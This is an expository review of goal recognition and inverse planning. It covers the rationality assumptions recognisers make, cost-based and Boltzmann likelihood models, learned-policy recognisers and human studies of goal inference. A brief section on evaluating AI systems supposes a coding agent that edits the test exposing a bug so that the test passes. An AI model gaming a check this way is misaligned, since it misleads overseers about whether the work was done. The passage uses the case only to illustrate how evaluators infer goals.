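# Optimality assumptions in goal recognition and inverse planning for AI agents

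## What does it mean to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour?

Goal recognition is the task of inferring which of several candidate goals an agent is pursuing, based on a partial record of its behaviour. The agent and the recogniser, which does the inferring, may each be a person, a robot or a piece of software. Early goal recognition programs helped dialogue systems work out what a user wanted, as Albrecht and Stone recount in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018). Later applications include care of the elderly, crime prevention and traffic monitoring. Goal recognition grew out of plan recognition, the task of inferring an agent's whole course of action as well as its goal. It had become a separate field by the time of Meneguzzi and Pereira's *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (2021).

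Most methods rely on an assumption about how agents behave, usually that the agent takes an optimal or near-optimal route to its goal. The assumption is natural enough that authors often leave it unstated, and those who state it don't all mean the same thing by it.

### States, costs and plans

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses an example from Blocks World, a toy problem about restacking blocks on a table. Each block has a letter on it, and the recogniser has to infer whether the agent is building a tower that spells RED, BED or SAD.

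A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, for instance that block E sits on block D. An action changes some of those facts. It has a cost and preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal holds. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan for the same goal costs less. Classical planning, the branch of AI that works with such models, commonly assigns every action a cost of 1, so an optimal plan is one with the fewest actions.

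The recogniser starts with a model of the domain, the initial state, a finite list of candidate goals and a sequence of observed actions. The sequence is usually incomplete because the recogniser misses some of the agent's actions. A plan fits the observations if it contains all of them in the right order, even if it also contains other actions. Observations can also be wrong. Masters and Vered, in *What's the Context?* (2021), note that authors use "noise" both for records of actions that never happened and for wasteful actions that did happen. They recommend keeping the word for the faulty records and calling the waste suboptimality, because a method that handles one may not handle the other.

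When actions have uncertain results, or the agent chooses with some randomness, a policy replaces the plan's fixed sequence of actions. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ replaces the goal and gives a numerical score to each action in each state. A good policy has a high expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A goal can also be written as a reward function. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), a study of how people infer goals from movement, does this by giving the agent a small negative reward for every move until it reaches the goal, and zero reward after that.

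### Why the recogniser needs a model of the agent

Suppose the recogniser has seen the agent put E on D and then pick R up off the table. These moves are consistent with RED, BED and SAD, because the agent can undo any move in Blocks World. It could put R back down and pick up B instead, which would make a valid plan for BED with two wasted moves. A plan for SAD would waste more. The recogniser therefore can't narrow down the candidates by checking whether each goal has some plan that fits the observed moves. To favour RED, it has to expect the agent not to waste moves.

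Bayes' rule shows where that expectation enters. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), set the problem up this way. For a candidate goal $G$ and observations $O$,

$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(O \mid G')\,P(G')}.$$

The prior $P(G)$ is the probability the recogniser assigns to goal $G$ before observing the agent. The likelihood $P(O \mid G)$ is the probability that an agent with that goal would produce the observations $O$. The posterior $P(G \mid O)$, which the recogniser is trying to find, is the probability of the goal given those observations. The prior can come from past experience, or the recogniser can assign all goals the same probability. The likelihood requires a behavioural model, which is a claim about how goals produce actions. The recogniser can't get this model from the observed actions.

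*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives an example that shows how much the inference depends on the model. A person leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the store take equally long, east then north or north then east, and the second runs through a park the person likes. The person sets off east.

For illustration, suppose the two goals have equal priors and the workplace, like the store, has two equally short routes, one starting east and one starting south. A recogniser that assumes a shortest route but treats both routes as equally likely gives the eastward step a probability of 1/2 under either goal, so the posterior stays at 50% each. A recogniser that accounts for the person's preference about the park might give the step a probability of only 1/20 if the goal is the store, which raises the workplace's posterior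 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If the person instead had a habit of starting south on the way to work and no preference about the park, the same arithmetic would put about 91% on the store. The step is the same in all three cases and every route is a shortest route, so even when the agent is certain to be optimal, the recogniser also needs a model of how the agent breaks ties.

Baker and colleagues call the problem ill-posed and compare it to vision, which has to recover a scene from an image. They describe a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a goal that hasn't changed, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. Each explanation combines a different goal, or series of goals, with a different assumption about how steadily she pursues it, and we can't tell from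 her movements alone which combination is right.

Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, names the two most common ways to supply the missing model. One is a plan library, a list of known ways to achieve each goal, which is laborious to build because someone has to write out the plans beforehand. The other is a description of the domain's facts and actions, which a planner uses to work out plans as needed. Elhadad and colleagues instead learn a policy for each goal from demonstrations, which is how their recogniser can pick up the park habit.

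The method of Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi comes closest to doing without a behavioural model. It relies on landmarks, facts that must hold at some point in every plan for a goal, and in its simplest form it scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has reached. An advantage is that good and bad planners have to pass the same landmarks. But an agent can pass many of a goal's landmarks while pursuing a different goal, so the score is evidence of a goal only under the behavioural assumption that agents that have reached many of its landmarks tend to be pursuing it.

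A behavioural model needs assumptions about more than the agent's efficiency. Albrecht and Stone ask whether the agent chooses deterministically or at random, whether its way of choosing stays fixed or changes, and whether the modeller knows which parts of the past influence its choices. Masters and Vered, who count 20 distinct assumptions in work on goal recognition, note that researchers also commonly assume the agent is unaware of the observer, or at least unaffected by it.

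### Goal recognition, inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning

Goal recognition is the problem of deciding which goal in a finite list best fits some observed behaviour. Inverse planning is a way to solve it. The recogniser uses a model of planning to predict what an agent with each goal would do, then compares those predictions with what the agent did. The planner in the model needn't be perfect. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from a few demonstrations, describes Bayesian inverse planning as treating behaviour as the output of a "(boundedly) rational planner". It adds that such methods typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones.

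Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a whole reward function that makes the observed behaviour approximately optimal, rather than choosing from a list of goals. This lets much more count as part of what the agent wants. A goal recogniser with two destinations on its list has to treat the walker's fondness for the park as a habit and account for it in the behavioural model. Inverse reinforcement learning can put it in the reward function, as a bonus for walking among trees. The line between what the agent wants and how it acts therefore depends partly on the method. The drawback of this extra freedom is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour optimal.

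### Four things that "rational" can mean

Discussions of these methods say that the agent is "rational" and then mean any of four different claims:

1. The agent is optimal. No other plan for its goal costs less than the one it carries out.
2. The agent is nearly optimal. Its plan costs at most a little more than the cheapest, say 10% more.
3. The agent moves directly. It takes the shortest path through space to where it's going.
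4. The agent is cost-sensitive. Of two plans for the same goal, it is more likely to take the cheaper one.

Ramírez and Geffner published two versions of their method, one that assumes the agent acts optimally and one that assumes only that it is sensitive to cost. The 2009 version kept a goal only if some optimal plan for it fitted the observations. Their 2010 paper shows an agent that wanders somewhat on a grid and ends up at a goal marked E. No optimal plan for any candidate goal fits that path, so the 2009 version would have rejected every goal, including the right one. The later version assumes only that lower-cost plans are more likely, and it ranks the goals instead of discarding them.

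An agent can be sensitive to cost and still rarely choose the lowest-cost plan. Suppose a goal has one plan of cost 10 and a thousand plans of cost 12, and each extra unit of cost halves the probability that the agent chooses a plan. Each cost-12 plan is then a quarter as likely as the cost-10 plan, but together they are 250 times as likely. The agent therefore takes the lowest-cost plan only about once in 250 runs, and otherwise its plan has a cost 20% above the minimum. This agent satisfies claim 4 but almost never satisfies claim 1 or claim 2.

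Directness is a geometric property, so it has no literal meaning for an agent that cooks or writes code. Even for movement, the direct paths and the optimal ones may differ unless cost is path length. In Ramírez and Geffner's grid, a horizontal or vertical move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs $\sqrt{2}$, so cost equals distance. Travelling four squares east in a straight line costs 4, while alternating northeast and southeast moves costs $4\sqrt{2}$, about 5.7. If every move costs 1, the usual default in classical planning, both paths cost 4, so the zigzag is also optimal even though it is less direct. Defining cost as time, energy or risk of collision could make different paths optimal.

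Masters and Vered observe that authors usually judge an agent's optimality by the observer's costs, not the agent's own. An agent that does very well by its own costs can therefore look wasteful or irrational. They also report that some papers use "rational" to mean fully optimal, while others use it to mean only cost-sensitive, which is the sense Masters and Vered prefer. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) uses the word to mean near-optimal when it describes the cost-based approach as assuming a rational agent and so treating agreement with near-optimal plans as evidence of a goal.

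It is hard to judge from behaviour whether an agent is rational while its goal is unknown. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, give the example of a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes and filling a pan with water is efficient for the potatoes and increasingly wasteful for the other two dishes. The recogniser can't tell whether the cook is rational without knowing the goal, which it was meant to infer by assuming the cook is rational. The exception is behaviour that wastes effort whichever candidate is true, such as heating the oven, which helps with none of the three dishes. Masters and Sardina confidently call that irrational, but the judgement depends on the list of candidates being complete, since a cook who heats the oven may be baking bread.

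### Dennett's intentional stance

The best-known name for this general strategy is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) describes it as attributing beliefs and desires to a system and predicting that it will do what would be rational given them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post, quotes his steps, in which an observer decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those ends. Dennett often used the example of a chess computer, many of whose moves can be predicted by someone who has never seen its code but asks what a good player who wanted to win would do. Any system whose behaviour can be predicted this way counts as an intentional system, "whatever its innards", so the attribution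 depends on the success of the predictions and makes no claim about mechanism.

Baker and colleagues describe inverse planning as using the assumption of rationality in reverse, to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. When the goal is already known, the assumption can be tested by predicting the agent's next move and checking whether the agent makes it. Inverse planning makes the assumption harder to test, because a move that looks irrational can usually be explained away by supposing a different goal.

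### Evaluators of AI systems

An evaluator who watches an AI agent work and then names its objective is doing goal recognition, usually without calculating any likelihoods. Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a bug and edits the test that exposes it. The evaluator can fairly conclude that the agent wanted the test to pass and didn't care about the bug, provided the agent could have fixed the bug and chooses its steps for their effects. If the agent edits files more or less haphazardly, the same edit is only weak evidence of its goal. The evaluator's conclusion depends on which kind of agent this is, but evaluators seldom say which kind they are assuming.

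Evaluators want to identify an agent's goal because a goal, unlike a list of past actions, helps predict what the agent will do in new situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) argue in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that if a system behaves as if it had a certain goal, one can predict its behaviour even where comprehensive safety testing isn't feasible. But a mistaken behavioural model would also produce wrong predictions in those situations, where nobody could catch the error. This is a particular concern for the standard models because, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning are unlikely to hold for agents built on large language models.

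## What do the main models assume about how an agent moves towards its goal?

The main models differ in how inefficiently they expect an agent to pursue a given goal, and in how they convert that inefficiency into a probability. They can be compared using an agent that moves on a grid, one square per step, north, south, east or west. Goal A lies four squares east and six north of the start. Goal B lies four squares west and six north, so each goal is 10 steps away. The agent goes north three times and then east once, which leaves it 6 steps from A and 8 from B. Including the four steps already taken, the shortest plan that fits the observations takes 10 steps for A and 12 for B.

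Write $c(G)$ for the cost of the cheapest plan for goal $G$, and $c(G,O)$ for the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that fits the observations $O$. The cost difference is

$$\Delta(G,O) = c(G,O) - c(G).$$

It is 0 for A and 2 for B, since an agent heading for B wastes one step going east and another coming back. The two goals have equal priors throughout.

### Agents that never waste a step

The strictest rule is the optimal-plan test in *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009), which keeps a goal only if $\Delta(G,O) = 0$. In the example, it keeps A and excludes B. A single wasted step permanently excludes a goal, because further observations can only raise $c(G,O)$. The rule also doesn't rank the goals it keeps, such as A and B after the three northward steps. It does allow the agent to take any of the 210 shortest routes to A.

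Some recognisers for robots allow less variation in the route. Tesch, Amado and Meneguzzi (2023), in *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space*, assume that agents "always prefer the cheapest cost trajectories". To save time, they compute a trajectory for each goal in advance and then compare the agent's position at each moment with the position the trajectory predicts. If the average gap is $\bar d$, the goal's score is $1 - e^{-1/\bar d}$. A goal can score badly if the agent takes a different shortest route to it from the one the planner returned. Suppose the planner's route to A goes east first and its route to B goes north first. The agent's four steps then lie an average of 3.2 squares from the route to A and 0.35 from the route to B, and A gets a probability of only 0.22, although the steps are consistent with an optimal walk to A. Tesch and colleagues reduce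 this problem by averaging over several trajectories for each goal. Adding a north-first route to A and a west-first route to B raises A's probability to 0.51.

*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) extends the 2009 rule to agents that waste steps. The extended rule keeps every goal whose ratio $c(G,O)/c(G)$ is no larger than the ratio for the agent's real plan and real goal. If the agent walks straight on to A, its real plan has a ratio of 1 and only A qualifies. If it wastes steps later and reaches A after 12 steps, its ratio is 1.2, and B qualifies too. The rule can't be used to recognise goals, because applying it requires knowing the agent's real plan and goal, but it serves as a reference solution for scoring other methods.

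### Agents that prefer cheaper plans

Ramírez and Geffner replaced the all-or-nothing test in 2010 with a likelihood:

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\,[c(G,O) - c(G,\bar O)]}}.$$

Here $c(G,\bar O)$ is the cost of the lowest-cost plan for $G$ that does not fit the observations, and β, the rationality parameter, is positive. The function is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as the cost of the observed behaviour rises relative to the alternative. Both goals in the example have other routes of cost 10, so the bracket equals the cost difference, 0 for A and 2 for B. With β = 1 the likelihoods are 0.50 and 0.12, and Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.81.

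This formula doesn't exclude B, or any other goal that the agent can still reach. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that the probability of a plan $\pi$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta c(\pi)}$, so lower-cost plans are more likely. The second, which Ramírez and Geffner call less obvious, is that the lowest-cost plan accounts for nearly all the probability, both among the plans that fit the observations and among those that don't, so the recogniser can ignore the rest. In their example, a goal has four plans of equal cost, and only one fits the observations. By the first assumption alone, an agent with that goal should be three times as likely to follow a plan that doesn't fit the observations as one that does, but the formula makes the two equally likely.

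Masters and Sardina's *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* gives a more extreme case, a grid with two shortest routes to one goal and 3,003 to another. If an agent takes a route that suits both goals, that should be good evidence for the first, because few of the routes to the second pass that way, but the formula gives both goals the same probability.

The number of optimal plans for a goal matters only when all of them fit the observations, for example because there is only one. Ramírez and Geffner describe an agent that moves north when one goal lies due north and two others lie to the northwest and northeast. Going north is optimal for all three, but the goal due north has no other shortest route, so any route to it that avoids the observed moves is longer. Its cost difference, $c(G,O) - c(G,\bar O)$, is therefore negative, and it comes out as the most probable goal. Masters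 and Sardina prove that subtracting the simpler $c(G)$ instead of $c(G,\bar O)$ changes the result only when every optimal plan fits the observations. This never happened in the scenarios they generated at random. The simpler version doesn't require searching for a plan that avoids the observations, and it ran several times faster.

All these formulas also require the recogniser to plan well, since a poor planner overestimates some of the costs. One of Ramírez and Geffner's tests used six lettered blocks and 20 candidate words. When the recogniser was given the complete plan and used an optimal planner, the true goal was always among those it ranked highest. With a fast, greedy planner, this happened 73% of the time. The optimal planner took about 2,100 seconds per problem on average, and the greedy one took 53 seconds.

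### Forgetting the route

For an agent moving over a map, Masters and Sardina go further and remove the observed route from the calculation. The cheapest plan through the observations consists of the journey so far and the shortest path from the current position $n$ to the goal. The journey so far costs the same whichever goal is true, so it has no effect on the ranking. They therefore rank goals by

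$$c(n,G) - c(s,G),$$

the distance from the current position minus the distance from the start $s$. This is −4 for A and −2 for B, so A still comes first.

This change keeps the ranking the same but alters the probabilities. Putting −4 and −2 into the sigmoid gives scores of 0.98 and 0.88, so A's probability falls from 0.81 to 0.53. Adding back the four steps travelled restores it to 0.81.

*Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) uses the example of airport surveillance. A passenger may cross the terminal several times to buy a paper, find a bathroom and get coffee. To rank the gates she may be heading for, the system needs only the entrance she used and her current location. A cost-based ranking therefore places no condition on the route, so a passenger who walked straight to that spot and one who took an hour get the same ranking. This is part of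 the reason such recognisers have trouble with agents that wander. The system can ignore the route because each observation is a location, which fixes the agent's whole state. An observed action, such as picking up a block, usually leaves much of the state undetermined.

### Waste in proportion to the journey

Mor Vered and Gal Kaminka, who work on recognising goals from movement through continuous space, divide the two costs where the earlier formulas subtract them. As Masters and Sardina set out their formula,

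$$P(G \mid O) \propto \frac{c(G)}{c(G,O)}.$$

The scores are 10/10 for A and 10/12 for B, which gives A a probability of 0.55. The score depends on wasted steps as a share of the journey. Two wasted steps reduce it to 0.83 if the goal was 10 steps away but only to 0.98 if it was 100 steps away, whereas the sigmoid gives the same result in both cases.

The ratio's probabilities also approach certainty very slowly. Suppose the agent continues to A by a shortest route and reaches it. B is then 8 steps away, so the shortest route to B that includes the observed moves is 18 steps long. The ratio still gives A a probability of only 0.64, whereas the sigmoid with β = 1 gives 0.999. Vered and Kaminka adopted the ratio because it had matched human performance at recognising intentions better than two other candidate formulas. It has no derivation from Bayes' rule.

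Vered and Kaminka sometimes add a stricter condition, under which their recogniser rules out a goal if the agent turns away from it by more than a set angle. This assumes that the agent heads directly towards its goal, which an agent on an optimal route may not do if it has to walk round a wall.

### Agents that choose one step at a time

Inverse planning, in the form that Baker and colleagues use, models the choice of each action and so needs no cost for a whole plan. The agent is Boltzmann-rational:

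$$\pi(a \mid s, G) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_G(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_G(s,a')}}.$$

$Q_G(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally for goal $G$. On the grid, it is minus the number of steps needed to reach the goal, including this one. If the agent is $d$ steps from its goal, a step towards the goal has value $-d$. A step away has value $-(d+2)$, because it leaves the agent $d+1$ steps from the goal. The step towards the goal is therefore $e^{2\beta}$ times as likely as the step away, or 7.4 times when β = 1.

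At every point on the observed path, two of the four moves shorten the route to each goal and two lengthen it. With β = 1, each move that shortens the route has a probability of 0.44 and each move that lengthens it has a probability of 0.06. If the goal is A, all four observed steps shorten the route, and their joint probability is $0.44^4$. If the goal is B, three steps shorten the route and the eastward step lengthens it, which gives $0.44^3 \times 0.06$. Three of the factors cancel, leaving a ratio of about 7.4 to 1 in favour of A, so the posterior for A is 7.4/(7.4 + 1), or 0.88.

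A plain exponential of the cost difference, $P(O \mid G) \propto e^{-\beta\Delta(G,O)}$, gives the same answer, with scores of 1 and 0.14. This formula follows from Ramírez and Geffner's first assumption if the recogniser compares the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan overall. Their sigmoid gives the lower figure of 0.81 because it halves A's score, to allow for other optimal routes that miss the observations, but reduces B's only slightly.

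The stepwise and whole-plan models agree here only because, at each step, the same number of moves shorten the route to each goal. If a goal lay due north, only one of the four moves would shorten the route, and the stepwise model would give a northward step a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.44 for goals A and B. The stepwise model therefore favours the goal straight ahead, as Ramírez and Geffner wanted. It does so gradually, and does not require the number of shortest routes to fall to one.

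Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, arrives at a similar model from another direction. It looks for a distribution over paths that matches certain averages in the observed behaviour, such as the length of the walk or the time spent in a park, and that is otherwise as random as possible. When actions have predictable results, the solution is

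$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{Z},$$

where $R(\zeta)$ is the total reward along path $\zeta$ and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all paths. The method then searches for the reward function that makes the observed paths most probable. There is no separate β because the size of the rewards does the same job: doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

With a reward of −1 per step, this model keeps Ramírez and Geffner's first assumption but drops the second, because it counts every plan. On a big grid, the number of plans grows almost fourfold with each extra step, while the weight of each plan shrinks by a factor of only 2.7. Longer plans therefore carry more total weight than shorter ones, $Z$ is infinite, and the model gives no answer for the worked example. Capping the path length or raising the cost per step avoids the problem. At a cost of 2 per step, equivalent to β =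 2, summing over all plans on an unbounded grid gives A a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.98 when only the best plan for each goal counts. The difference is mostly because the agent has more shortest routes to B from its current position (56, against 20 to A), which partly offset B's extra cost.

### What β does and who sets it

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the recogniser expects the agent to choose the lower-cost option. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, so its behaviour gives no evidence about its goal and the posterior equals the prior. As β grows without limit, all the probability goes to the goals with the smallest cost difference. Meneguzzi and colleagues define this set of goals as a solution in its own right. The limit is slightly less strict than the 2009 rule, because it always leaves at least one goal.

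The probability of goal A in the worked example depends on β as follows. The cost ratio has no β and stays at 0.55.

| β | 2010 sigmoid | Start and current position only, same sigmoid | Step-by-step Boltzmann choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The third column rises and then falls. Both of its cost differences are negative, so a large β brings both scores so close to the sigmoid's maximum of 1 that they can't be told apart. The shortcut is therefore useful for its ranking but not for its probabilities.

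In most of this work the designer of the recogniser chooses β. Ramírez and Geffner specify only that it is a positive constant. Masters and Sardina explain that a value above 1 penalises slight departures from the optimum, while a value between 0 and 1 reflects doubt that the agent is sensitive to the observer's costs. But interpreting β requires knowing the unit of cost. A β of 1 per minute is the same as a β of 1/60 per second, so the same number can describe a careful agent or a careless one depending on the units of the cost function.

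The choice of β can also affect how important a finding looks. When Masters and Sardina recreated the example with a goal due north, the original formula gave that goal a probability of 0.342 and the other two 0.329 each, which makes the case look unimportant. Those figures correspond to a β of about 0.04. With β = 1, the formula would have given the goal due north a probability of 0.47.

Someone who has watched the agent earlier, when its goal was known, can estimate β from how often it took the better step. On this grid, taking the better step 88% of the time would indicate a β of 1. Baker and colleagues instead fitted β to the judgements of human observers, so their value measures how rational people expect an agent to be. Without such data, the recogniser's designer has to guess β.

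Lowering β is the usual way to allow for an agent's mistakes, and it works when the mistakes are random. Suppose the agent wants B, which is to the west, and sometimes steps east by mistake. It will still go west more often than east, so with enough steps the evidence favours B, even if β is set too high or too low.

Errors caused by an agent's habits don't average out over repeated observations. Suppose the agent goes to B every morning and always begins with one step east, because it likes to leave by the east door. Given only this first step, a recogniser with β = 1 assigns A a probability of 0.88. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces that to 0.55, but if the goal is known to be the same every day and the recogniser combines ten mornings, the probability is 0.88 again. No positive β makes the eastward step count in favour of B, because every version of the model treats higher-cost steps as less likely.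 At β = 0 the step has no effect. Someone who knew about the habit could have treated the step as strong evidence for B.

The same limit applies to habits that don't lengthen the route, such as the walker's preference for the park. A Boltzmann model that counts only length gives equally good moves equal probability at every value of β. Elhadad and colleagues, citing Lindner and El-Assady, say that Boltzmann models often can't capture behaviour shaped by preferences, social norms or learned rules of thumb. Inverse reinforcement learning can find a reward for the park only if the designer has included a feature that distinguishes the park from other routes.

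### Recognisers that learn a policy for each goal

Planners need a hand-written description of the domain and take time to run. Two recent recognisers use reinforcement learning to avoid both problems. They train a policy for each candidate goal in advance by trial and error, then check which policy best matches the observed behaviour.

Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, call their system GRAQL. For each goal, a standard algorithm called Q-learning explores the environment and fills in a table of values $Q_G(s,a)$. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9. Wasted steps incur no penalty, but they delay the reward and so reduce its value. The system turns the table into a policy by dividing each action's value by the total:

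$$\pi_G(a \mid s) = \frac{Q_G(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} Q_G(s,a')}.$$

Amado and colleagues call GRAQL's policy formula a softmax, the usual name for the Boltzmann formula, although it contains no exponential and no β. On a grid, the two formulas give the same policy. Once the table is fully trained, a move that leaves the agent $d$ steps from the goal has the value $100 \times 0.9^d$. Since $0.9^d$ equals $e^{-0.105d}$, GRAQL's policy is exactly the Boltzmann policy with β = 0.105. The discount factor therefore determines β, so a designer who picks 0.9 because it is a common choice for training also sets how rational the observed agent is assumed to be.

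GRAQL offers three ways to compare the observations with each table:

- MaxUtil adds up the values of the observed actions. With fully trained tables, the worked example scores 183 for A and 173 for B.
- A version of KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, compares the policy with one that always takes the observed actions.
- Divergence Point looks for the first observed action whose probability under the policy is no more than a threshold, which Amado and colleagues set at 0.1. It can't separate A from B, because even the eastward step has a probability of 0.22 under B.

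Amado and colleagues stop training after 500 episodes per goal, whether or not the values have settled. They note that the policies can be poor at reaching their goals and still be good enough to tell the goals apart. But the training pushes every table towards the values of an agent that collects its reward as soon as possible, and the tests also used such agents, with plans generated by an optimal planner. For the noisy trials, the researchers inserted two wrong actions at a random point and then let the planner continue optimally from the resulting state. In the block-stacking problems, when the recogniser was given half of the actions, this noise lowered the F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) from 1.00 to 0.40 for KL divergence and from 1.00 to 0.90 for MaxUtil.

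*Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) describes DRACO, which replaces the tables with neural networks and can therefore work from images or from the continuous movements of a robot arm. DRACO trains one policy per goal with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward at each step is minus the distance between the goal and the state the action leads to, so an agent maximises it by getting close to the goal quickly and staying there. The reward also builds in some directness, since it favours whichever of two equally long routes closes the distance sooner.

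DRACO can compare the observations with a policy in two ways. The first, based on the Wasserstein distance, draws an action from the policy in each observed state and averages the gaps between those actions and the agent's own. The second is a Z-score, which counts how many standard deviations the agent's action lies from the policy's average action. The standard deviation works like an inverse β, because a given departure counts more against the goal when the standard deviation is smaller. It is learned during training rather than chosen directly. Nageris and colleagues found that the Z-score did better than the Wasserstein measure only after long training, which they attribute to the time the standard deviation takes to stabilise.

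They also state the weakest assumption of any method here. The policy for each goal needn't be optimal, but it must resemble the agent's behaviour in pursuit of that goal more than its behaviour in pursuit of any other. Many inefficient agents would satisfy this assumption, but training doesn't ensure that a particular agent does, because the policies are learned from the reward and not from the agent's behaviour. For the agent that leaves by the east door, the policy trained for B goes north or west, the policy trained for A goes north or east, and the agent's first step matches the policy for A.

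Nageris and colleagues tested DRACO on agents trained with A2C, a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Adding suboptimal actions in 10% or 20% of states hardly changed performance on the robot arm. Those agents were reward-maximisers with random mistakes, so the result supports the assumption only for the kind of error that a lower β could already handle. Elhadad and colleagues, who use GRAQL and DRACO as baselines for their own recogniser, group reinforcement learning methods with classical plan recognition and inverse planning as models that "expect rational or reward-maximizing behavior".

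## Do people read goals from efficient movement?

Researchers often defend the assumption that agents act efficiently by arguing that people make the same assumption. Whether people do matters because the evaluator who decides what goal an AI system was pursuing is usually a person.

### Infants and the jumping circle

Some of the earliest evidence comes from infants. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle repeatedly reached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle. Once the infants were used to this, the researchers removed the rectangle, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, so they seem to have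 expected the circle to take the shorter route once it could. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) reports that nine-month-olds responded the same way in related studies.

Csibra and Gergely explain the result by a "principle of rational action", under which a goal explains an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach it in the circumstances. The jump was justified only when the rectangle was there. On their account, infants only have to relate the movement, its end point and the obstacle, and don't have to credit the circle with desires or beliefs. Infants responded similarly when the researchers removed cues, such as self-propelled movement, that might make a circle look alive. Csibra and Gergely concede that they can't rule out that infants attribute desires. Premack and Premack found the 1995 data interesting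 but argued that the data didn't support Gergely and colleagues' interpretation.

Even taken at face value, the experiment compares only two routes, and the straight one is shorter and more direct. Infants who expect the most efficient possible route would look longer at the jump, but so would infants who expect only a more efficient route over a less efficient one. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) adopts the stronger reading, that actions reach goals "by the most efficient means available".

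According to Liu and Spelke's (2017) summary of the research, children assume by the age of five that people plan their actions to get the most benefit for the least cost. Children of that age also attribute beliefs, so they can treat people as rational in cases where an infant couldn't. For example, searching an empty cupboard for biscuits makes sense if the person believes the biscuits are there. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children come to attribute beliefs partly because doing so lets them keep assuming that people are rational when an action doesn't fit the facts.

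### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues compared adults' judgements with the predictions of explicit models. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move across a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien on its way to one of three goals marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, and in some versions it had a gap. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

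The clearest evidence that people expected efficiency comes from comparing a solid wall with one that had a gap. When the wall was solid and the alien went around it, people rated goals A and B about equally likely, because the shortest route to either went that way. When the wall had a gap and the alien still went around, they rated B lower, because going through the gap would have been a shorter route to B. The alien moved the same way in both cases, so people must have been comparing its path with one it hadn't taken.

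In the second experiment, people saw a whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on it. In the third, they saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and predicted how it would travel from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compared four models with these judgements. All four assume Boltzmann-rational choice but differ in what the alien's goal can be. The table gives each model's correlation with people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

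| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change after any step | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal, possibly with a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest step counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model did worst because it can explain a detour only as random error. To fit the first experiment, it needed a β of 0.5, at which a move one unit worse than the best is still 61% as likely. The changing-goal model fitted best with a β of 2, at which the figure is 14%. The lower β treats the alien as more careless, so each step changes the fixed-goal model's estimate less. When the alien went round a wall with a gap in it, which suggested A, and then stepped towards B, people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still rated A more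 likely because of the earlier evidence against B.

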